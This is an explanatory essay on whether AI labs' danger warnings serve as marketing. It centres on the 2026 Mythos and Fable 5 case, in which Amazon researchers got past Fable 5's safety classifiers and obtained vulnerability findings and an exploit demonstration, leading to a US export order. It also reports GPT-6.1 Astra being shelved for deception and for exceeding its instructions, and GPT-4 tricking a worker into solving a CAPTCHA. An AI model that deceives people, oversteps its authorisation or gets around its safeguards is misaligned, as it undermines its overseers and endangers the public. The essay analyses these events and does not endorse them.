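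Other critics think the warnings also distract people, an idea the BBC explored in "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender's comment to the BBC about a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Bender thinks such claims draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953. The cigarette makers answered the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, and Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies hold off regulation by filling the debate with talk of future risks.

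The distraction argument fits warnings about human extinction better than warnings about Mythos. The flaws Anthropic reported in OpenBSD and FreeBSD already existed, and maintainers could repair them the same month.

Critics can also spread hype, by accepting a company's boasts about what its technology can do and predicting disaster instead of benefits. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, calls this "criti-hype". A company that warns about its own model's capabilities makes both the boast and the criticism.

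Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the historian Yuval Noah Harari retells a story about GPT-4 tricking a human worker into solving a puzzle designed to keep bots out. His version closely follows OpenAI's own system card, which leaves out the human testers' prompts and interventions. Quanta Magazine suggests that a company might volunteer such a story because it is "the best advertising money can't buy".

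Something similar happened with Mythos. The headline of Small (2026), *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision’*, attributes the quoted phrase to Anthropic, but in the article it comes from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher. Anthropic's system card had rated the model's catastrophic risks as "low". A reader who saw only the headline would have blamed Anthropic for an exaggeration it didn't make, though the company still got the publicity.

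### What a company might gain

Critics allege four kinds of gain: news coverage, the appeal of something scarce, investors' interest and rules that hurt competitors.

The coverage was large, and some of it was publicity that advertising could not have bought. Newport describes how Thomas Friedman interrupted his New York Times commentary on the war with Iran to tell millions of readers about Mythos, and called the decision to withhold it a "terrifying warning sign".

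Scarcity makes a product more attractive but harder to test. Malik (2026) calls Mythos "controlled revelation" and mocks Project Glasswing for being named after a butterfly with transparent wings when outsiders can't see into the project. He thinks each of Anthropic's claims is defensible but the overall picture is "manufactured". AISI and other outsiders had tested the model themselves by the time he published this in June, so his claim that no proof exists that would survive scrutiny was too strong.

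The charge about investors is harder to assess. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, expects doomsday claims to grow louder as AI companies try to justify their valuations. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, seven months after the Mythos warning. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, describes how Dario Amodei's September call for an industry slowdown turned the conversation from the coming share sales to AI risk within a weekend. Investors who hear that a model is dangerously capable may well value its maker more highly. But a company that expects to raise money every year is always within months of a funding round, so timing alone is weak evidence that a warning was aimed at investors.

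Bode also accuses executives of scaring lawmakers into passing rules that the companies get to write and that hurt smaller or foreign competitors. A dispute in July gives this some support. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed a public letter about open models, but Anthropic did not. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open models. He called the less capable ones "a public good" and thought barring American companies from using Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments. But he still wanted tighter controls on advanced chips going to authoritarian governments, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

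The rules that Amodei proposed in November would also bind Anthropic. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside each leading lab. A rich company can bear the cost of complying more easily than a poor one, so the rules might still help Anthropic on balance. Yet in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports all three measures and wants the government to go much further. He works for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has no models to sell.

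### Where the marketing explanation falls short

The simplest reply is that marketing doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales, even if the model's running costs made the sacrifice smaller than it looked. The filters on Fable 5 were also strict enough to interfere with some outsiders' legitimate tests. Filters like these keep annoying paying customers after the publicity ends, so a company that only wanted its model to seem dangerous would have little reason to make them so strict.

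Outsiders have also confirmed part of the Mythos warning. Epoch AI put the model about seven months ahead of trend, mainly in exploit development. In April, Newport had called the model only "solid incremental progress" over Opus 4.6, citing a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark. The improvement looks more impressive when measured by the failure rate, which fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Newport also listed two experiments in which small, cheap models recovered Anthropic's findings, one from the head of Hugging Face and one from Stanislav Fort of AISLE. A reader pointed out that the first was just a report of the second, so Newport had counted one experiment twice.

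Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* stresses that Mythos's hacking skill came from general improvements, not from special training in hacking. If so, other labs' next models would soon have the same skill, and a warning about Mythos was also a useful warning about them.

In June, Newport made a different argument in *Dear AI Companies*, one that doesn't depend on how good the model is. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls such publicity "doom trolling". He argues that companies that believe their warnings should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that companies that don't are frightening millions of people for money.

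This argument leaves out Amodei's actual position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. In November he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This position may be mistaken or suspiciously convenient, but someone could sincerely hold it. Newport's argument is also about whether the companies behave well, so it doesn't help software makers decide whether to expect more attacks. His advice that labs should behave like ordinary consumer companies would leave the public with less information about real flaws.

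Several critics accept that a warning can be both sincere and profitable. Bode thinks some of the alarm comes from engineers who are sincerely frightened by their own programs, and the rest from executives with something to sell. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus says the model is probably less alarming than Anthropic suggested, but praises the company for "admirable restraint" in not releasing it. He also reports a friend's view that governments need to oversee the companies because nobody can tell real concern from fear used as marketing.

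Outsiders can often judge a warning by what the company did and what it allowed others to check, even though the friend is right that they can't read executives' minds.

### Six tests

A warning is more credible when the company makes a sacrifice that a bluffing company would find harder to make. Most estimates of the sacrifice come from the company itself, so outsiders should look for losses they can see, such as a cancelled launch. A visible loss is some evidence that the company believes its warning, but the company may still be wrong.

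**Can outsiders check it?** Of the six questions, only this one bears directly on whether the danger is real. The answer is very little help in judging motive, since a cynical company may publish accurate test results to impress customers.

**Did the company change its own conduct?** A company that believes a model is dangerous should also be careful with it in private. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The pause inconvenienced OpenAI's own researchers, but it also brought publicity, because OpenAI gave the news to Axios first.

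**Did it come with a launch or a funding round?** Sacks's complaint concerns this test. It is weaker than it sounds, because a lab learns what a model can do when it finishes training it, so honest warnings also cluster around launches. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day GPT-6 Astra came out, introduces it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed and in the next sentence gives its "Critical" danger rating. Both statements belong in a safety document, but together they also work very well as advertising. A warning made when there is nothing to sell is stronger evidence of concern than a launch-day warning is of cynicism.

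One sign of a genuine safety warning is that it says what would end the restriction on the model. A company worried about a specific danger can usually describe what it needs to fix, while a company that benefits from making its model seem scarce gains by not saying. A clear condition also lets outsiders notice if the company later drops it. A vague warning can still be honest, though, because the company may not yet know which safeguards will work.

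**Does the company's language stay the same when the warning becomes inconvenient?** A company that calls its model terrifying in a press release should not call it ordinary when a regulator asks. Outsiders can apply this test only after the warning has started to hurt the company, and they have to allow for new evidence, because a company is right to soften its language if its tests came out better.

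The table applies the tests to four models.

| Test | GPT-2 (2019) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for the warning | Little: OpenAI had no product to sell | Yes, though high running costs reduced the loss | Yes: cancelled a planned October release | A little: a short delay in wider sales |
| Outsiders can check it | Hardly at first; better after others rebuilt the model | Partly at launch; much better by June | Hardly | Partly, after the October safety report |
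| Changed its conduct | Yes: staged release | Yes: selected users only | Yes: no release | Yes: vetted defenders first |
| Came with a launch or funding | Research announcement; profit-making arm followed within a month | Model announcement; share sale seven months later | No launch; share sale in preparation | Launch of a flagship model |
| Names what would end the restriction | Not at first | Yes, roughly: safeguards that block the worst outputs | No | Roughly: Google's own judgment that the model is robust |
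| Language stays the same | OpenAI reported evidence against its own fear | Tested by the government's order in June | Hard to judge without a published standard | Not yet tested |

The rows answer different questions, so it would be a mistake to choose between the columns by adding them up. The warning about GPT-2, for instance, looks sincere on most rows, but that doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

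The timing of OpenAI's funding is the most suspicious part of GPT-2's record. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, less than a month after the warning, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. But when OpenAI finished the staged release, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which a company using fear to attract investors would have had little reason to publish.

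GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case to explain as marketing. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. Hacking skill appeals to security companies, but hardly anyone wants to buy a model that misleads its user and acts without authorisation. OpenAI was admitting a defect, and at most advertising its own caution, which could still be valuable before a share sale.

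The same warning is hard for outsiders to check. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision, but the company did not explain precisely where the bar was. The experts in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not defined what it meant by staying within "scope and authorisation". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without knowing the standard, outsiders also can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which was available to the public by November, met it or whether OpenAI lowered it.

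Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon looks most like an ordinary product launch. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's claim that the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that paying customers would get access next and that Google gave no date for a general launch. Giving access first to defenders, then to paying customers, then to everyone else makes sense for both safety and sales. Google published its fuller explanation, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October, two weeks after the headlines. Google would have acted in much the same way if its main aim had been to build anticipation, though none of this suggests that it exaggerated.

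Mythos Preview does better than Argon on cost and on outside checks. In April, Anthropic had also named a rough condition for wider sales, so releasing Fable 5 in June did not contradict the warning. The weak point is that Anthropic decided for itself whether the condition had been met.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. These waits respond to the worry that AI models will help build better AI models, faster and faster,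 until people can no longer keep up.

Outsiders could estimate how much these steps would slow things down. The AI Futures Project has a model of how AI speeds up AI research, and two teams ran the proposals through it: Lifland's, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.)

| Step | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
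|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

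Lifland's figures are medians, and he thinks the first is slightly too low. Even so, the six-week delay gains only an estimated 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of its length. This is mainly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the model it starts training in January can benefit from what the staff learn before then. The 14-day wait gains more because it would apply to each new model, but its effect is also limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

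Three days is less than 1% of the target Amodei himself had set. Gould and Bostock quote his September argument that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14 days. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the November essay, he decided he should have written 85 instead of 50. Häggström believes the danger is real but complains that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its words. Newport makes a similar charge of hypocrisy, though he starts from the opposite view of the danger.

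These estimates measure how long the delay postpones the danger, not how much it costs Anthropic. Releasing a model six weeks late means losing six weeks of sales at the premium that the newest model commands and giving competitors time to catch up, which could cost a lot of money. The delay may therefore be a fairly costly signal even though it is a very weak safety measure. It does not clearly distinguish a careful company from one that merely wants to look careful, which would lose about as much. The delay counts for more than the essay alone, but it is far too small to show that Anthropic would accept a very large loss.

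Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains instead that Amodei seems to feel obliged to begin his essays with AI's great potential. The September essay does open with the claim that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. That first page could be read as a sales pitch to investors, while a regulator could treat the rest as an admission of danger, though Amodei may believe both parts.

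### How investors and the public have reacted

Anthropic's shares were up about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the November announcement, a week after dipping below their $83 offering price, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). This is consistent with investors rewarding warnings, but one morning's trading can't establish that they do. Investors learned several other things that day, including Amodei's proposals for new laws and Anthropic's announcement of a theoretical attack on new encryption standards. Newly listed shares are also volatile. A proper study would compare share movements after many such announcements with those of similar companies.

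A warning that no company had planned drew the largest recorded public reaction. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported 142 million views on X within about a day and a half. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who stayed at the company, publicly agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of this happening in the next decade above 10%.

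Fortune (2026) points out that more senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023 but reached far fewer people. It attributes the difference to the political climate. If that is right, a warning's effect depends heavily on when people hear it, and a company can't count on getting the attention it wants.

In Congress, the warnings prompted criticism and calls for restrictions, which a marketing campaign would try to avoid. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of racing to build "a death machine". Even Senator Ted Cruz, who usually stresses the need to beat China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails. Axios describes the labs as "in full panic" over public hostility to AI, which makes it unlikely that they see fear as a dependable way to sell their products.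 Fear may help sell security software to companies and also turn voters against the industry.

In August, Amodei rejected the idea that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would win back the public, saying that most people now find promises to cure cancer deceptive (quoted in Willison 2026). He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had yet to deliver the benefits they promised. This answer is convenient for him because his warnings have been blamed for the distrust, but Axios also found that most people see AI as only modestly useful.

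The evidence is better on whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, as Bender and Kayser-Bril fear. In three survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain different headlines about AI, then asked about their worries. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more to begin with. The experiments measured ordinary people's opinions, so talk of catastrophe could still distract lawmakers.

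None of these results directly tests the central marketing claim, that a warning makes buyers think more highly of a model. Page views don't measure what people concluded, and the Zurich experiments didn't ask participants what they would pay. A direct test would give business customers identical performance figures for a model, add a danger warning for half of them, and compare how capable the two groups thought the model was and whether they would buy it.

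## When a warning is used to restrict the product: the order of June 2026

Officials reacted to Anthropic's warning far more visibly than buyers did. On 12 June 2026, nine weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic took both offline for everyone that evening. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, call the order the US government's first explicit limit on the release of a leading AI model. David Sacks defended the order the next day, relying heavily on what Anthropic had said about its own product.

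### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on Tuesday 9 June. In its launch post, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". It also warned that, without safeguards, people could use the model's hacking skill to do serious damage.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that flag requests about hacking, dangerous biology and a few other subjects. When a request is flagged, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, and reported that more than 95% of sessions never triggered them. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model then "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

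Anthropic wrote that it probably couldn't rule out universal jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch attackers before they did much harm. Outside researchers who were offered rewards had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but Britain's AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial test.

Anthropic also said it had consulted the government, though accounts of this differ. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given notice of the launch several times and that officials did not object. Axios' *They screwed us* reports Anthropic's claim that the government had explicitly approved the release. This is a stronger claim, since officials can fail to object to something they haven't approved.

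### What Amazon found and whom it told

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first partners in Project Glasswing. Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after the launch and found a way to phrase requests so that the classifiers didn't block them. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

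Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the hacking capabilities of every leading lab's models, not only Anthropic's.

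Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but doesn't name them. Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Its motive is hard to guess, since it stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. GeekWire reports that Amazon planned to invest up to $20 billion more in Anthropic.

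The Next Web's timeline, *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*, instead identifies the bypass as a technique that somebody posted on X on 10 June. There may have been two bypasses, but Anthropic later named the Amazon report, as did several sources close to the government, so Amazon's finding was almost certainly the one that led to the order.

### Friday 12 June

The two sides describe that Friday differently. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, quotes Politico's report at length and sides with Anthropic.

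According to that report, Dario Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen officials, including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but would not commit to pulling the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Officials claimed they could not reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false", and a journalist who was at its headquarters that day also denied it.

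The other parts of the two accounts are easier to reconcile. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. ran out at 2.30, and Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21, so officials had nearly three more hours to plead. They could also have pleaded for hours without explaining the threat. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

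In the letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, reports that he also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

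### An order the public could not read

The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce sends "is informed" letters privately, often to tell a maker of chips or chip-making equipment that it needs a licence to deal with a particular Chinese customer. Commerce had never used such a letter so broadly, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also calls the step unprecedented.

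Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June, reporting that Lutnick gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary. A Reuters report from the same day, carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says he cited the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries would use the models. The two accounts can both be right, because Lutnick named a kind of risk but didn't explain why these models posed it. Anthropic had to infer from its conversations that the jailbreak was the problem.

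### Sacks's argument

Sacks set out the government's case on X on Saturday 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* and The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026) both describe the post. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anthropic promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon and lobbied for the government to regulate it as one.
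2. Fable is "Mythos with guardrails", so only the guardrails keep the weapon out of the public's hands.
3. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government found a way through the guardrails.
4. Anthropic must therefore fix the hole, "big or small", or withdraw the model.
5. Amodei refused to do either because he didn't think the jailbreak was serious, which contradicts Anthropic's claim to put safety first.

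Sacks added that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. Anthropic denies refusing to fix anything and says the government never gave it specific flaws to fix.

The claim that Fable is Mythos behind safeguards is true, and Anthropic said so at the launch. Sacks's term "cyberweapon" is a hostile but not absurd summary of what the company had said about Mythos. In April Anthropic had warned of severe consequences for national security, and in June it wrote that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". The term leaves out that Anthropic had also spent two months showing that defenders could use the same skill to repair software.

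Sacks had changed his position too. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation, and in April he was still complaining about its alarming studies. If those criticisms were right, Mythos was less dangerous than Anthropic said, and a hole in Fable's guardrails mattered less. He may have changed his mind when he saw what Mythos could do, or he may only have been holding Anthropic to its own words. That is fair in an argument about hypocrisy, but a company can contradict itself about a harmless flaw, so hypocrisy alone can't show that the public was in danger.

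### Anthropic's reply

On 12 June Anthropic responded that the government was recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It said that every company's safeguards have weaknesses of this kind, and that applying the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It had told the public at launch to expect some jailbreaks.

Anthropic also objected to the process. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law whose procedure is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In its view, a private letter that didn't explain the danger met none of these conditions.

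Anthropic published the technical evidence later, on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had given weaker models the tasks from Amazon's report, and several, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models could write the same exploit demonstration, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

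### Did the bypass reach the dangerous ability?

Sacks infers from "the guardrails failed" that "the weapon was loose". This follows only if the bypass let users do the things that made Mythos dangerous.

Anthropic designed its classifiers to block more than dangerous work. They stop clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which could come from an attacker or a defender. As a wide safety margin, they also stop requests that are probably harmless. A user who gets past the classifiers may therefore have only gotten help with one of these probably harmless requests. Anthropic puts Amazon's bypass in this minor category.

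The comparison with weaker models supports Anthropic. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same demonstration, Fable's output wasn't evidence of exceptional skill, and taking Fable offline did little to stop anyone getting that output. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day. Security leaders, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, made a similar case in an open letter. But Moussouris had received the report from Anthropic, and the signatories described their account of the report as their "understanding".

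Even so, the comparison tests only what the model produced, not what the technique could have produced. Amazon's researchers may have tried the technique on easy flaws because those were quick to test. Weaker models would then reproduce the results even if the technique also worked on hard flaws. A better experiment would test whether Amazon's technique gets Fable 5 to complete tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic says the technique gave no access to such abilities, but the only results in its post are the reproductions.

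Officials couldn't have known the answer on that Friday afternoon, and Anthropic probably couldn't have been sure of it either. That uncertainty is a good argument for a short pause while experts looked at the report, but a much weaker one for a worldwide licence requirement with no end date. Neither the government nor Amazon has explained publicly what in the report was more dangerous than Anthropic admits, and until one of them does, the public evidence favours Anthropic on this point.

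### Where Anthropic's reply is weak

Anthropic had told the public that it could sell Fable 5 safely because of safeguards. Any working bypass was therefore evidence about whether the release was safe, and officials were entitled to ask about it.

Amazon's researchers also had the bypass within about two days of the launch. Anthropic's stated strategy was to make jailbreaks either narrow or a great deal of work to produce. This one doesn't seem to have taken much work, so the defence depends entirely on its being narrow. Anthropic had also promised thorough monitoring to catch successful attacks, but it describes learning of the technique from Amazon's report and doesn't mention its own monitoring detecting it.

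The jailbreak revealed a flaw in Fable's safety systems, even if a small one. By Anthropic's own description, the classifiers should block requests to find vulnerabilities, and the company later trained a new classifier to stop the technique. But according to Axios, Anthropic officials argued on the Friday calls that the jailbreak did not reveal a flaw. Moussouris likewise said the model had done exactly what it was meant to do.

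Anthropic's first statement also left out an exploit. On 12 June the company wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it disclosed that in one case the model had also written code to exploit a flaw. Weaker models could do this too, so the omission may not change the conclusion. But Anthropic had said publicly in the spring that exploits were the more serious part of the danger, so it should have mentioned this one in its first statement.

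Gizmodo's *Class of AI Models Hyped as Scarily Powerful Apparently Scared the Government* finds it odd that a company that had announced an unprecedented danger was now calling its model's findings minor and relatively simple. Anthropic's tone did change. In April it made headlines with the thousands of flaws its model could find, and in June it called finding flaws "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Still, finding a 27-year-old bug that every expert had missed is different from finding a known bug that Haiku can also find. Anthropic also did not withdraw its warning to get its product back. In its 30 June post, it still described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

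### Is using a chatbot an export?

Lawyers also doubted the order because export law governs the transfer of technology to foreigners, and people who use Fable 5 never receive the model. They send it text over the internet and get text back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and that Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet he applied it to all foreign nationals.

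The government's best answer is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. If that works, access to a model gives away some of the technology. Anthropic has often warned that foreign labs do this, and one of Fable's classifiers is meant to block it, so here too Commerce could use the company's own warnings against it. Harvard Law Review is not persuaded, because the same rules exempt finished software from the controls on foreigners inside the United States, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer the original code from it.

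Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated.

In July, Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for the order, who runs the Commerce bureau that issues export licences. He would not confirm that Jassy had called anyone. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's testing body.

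Only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the letter, which left little time to evaluate anything. But officials had been studying models of this class since at least April, so they may have finished their assessment before Amazon's report. The harder problem for Kessler is that, according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had supposedly made the order necessary. The government could settle the matter by publishing the evaluation.

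### Did the warning cause the order?

The warning helped the government explain the order. Sacks used it as his opening premise, and because of it Bessent was already in charge of the subject when Jassy called. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set", and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration first. The official may have meant what Mythos could do or what Anthropic had said about it. Independent testers had confirmed much of its ability by then, so the government might have worried about Mythos even if Anthropic had announced it quietly.

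The best documented of the other causes is a dispute over who abroad was using Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post account that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. News reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. Someone close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Axios reported that officials first threatened export controls over this dispute, a couple of weeks before the order. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

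One person familiar with the matter attributed the order partly to suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic says nobody raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak.

The order fits this worry better than Sacks's argument. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, but Lutnick restricted only foreigners. He also restricted Mythos 5, whose users didn't need a jailbreak because Anthropic had already lifted its hacking safeguards for them. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, when he withdrew the controls he referred to "diversion risks", the danger that a technology ends up with the wrong users. But officials may mainly have wanted Fable offline, and export control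 may have been the only fast tool they had.

Bad relations made a harsh response more likely. "They screwed us," an administration official told Axios, and complained that Anthropic had taken "the wrong fork" at every point. Another source said the company and the administration "speak in different languages". Some officials were annoyed that Anthropic had sought support from Moussouris, whom they regarded as a "radical Democrat", though her politics have no bearing on whether she read the report correctly. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company in a separate dispute. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the blacklisting online in the days after the shutdown.

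Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. This is a weak explanation on its own, because the order set up a voluntary scheme and ruled out mandatory licensing. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites critics who said the export controls amounted to a licensing system.

### OpenAI's model was held back too

Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had issued no comparable warning about it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described Sol, the strongest of three versions, as better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks, and rated it below "Critical" on the company's scale.

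| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's description | Mythos 5 has the strongest hacking skill of any model; Fable 5 is safe for general use because of its safeguards | Below OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking |
| When the government stepped in | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| What it used | An order with criminal and civil penalties | A request |
| Who had access during the restriction | Nobody for two weeks, then selected US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 companies at first |
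| General release | Fable 5 returned on 1 July | 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch |

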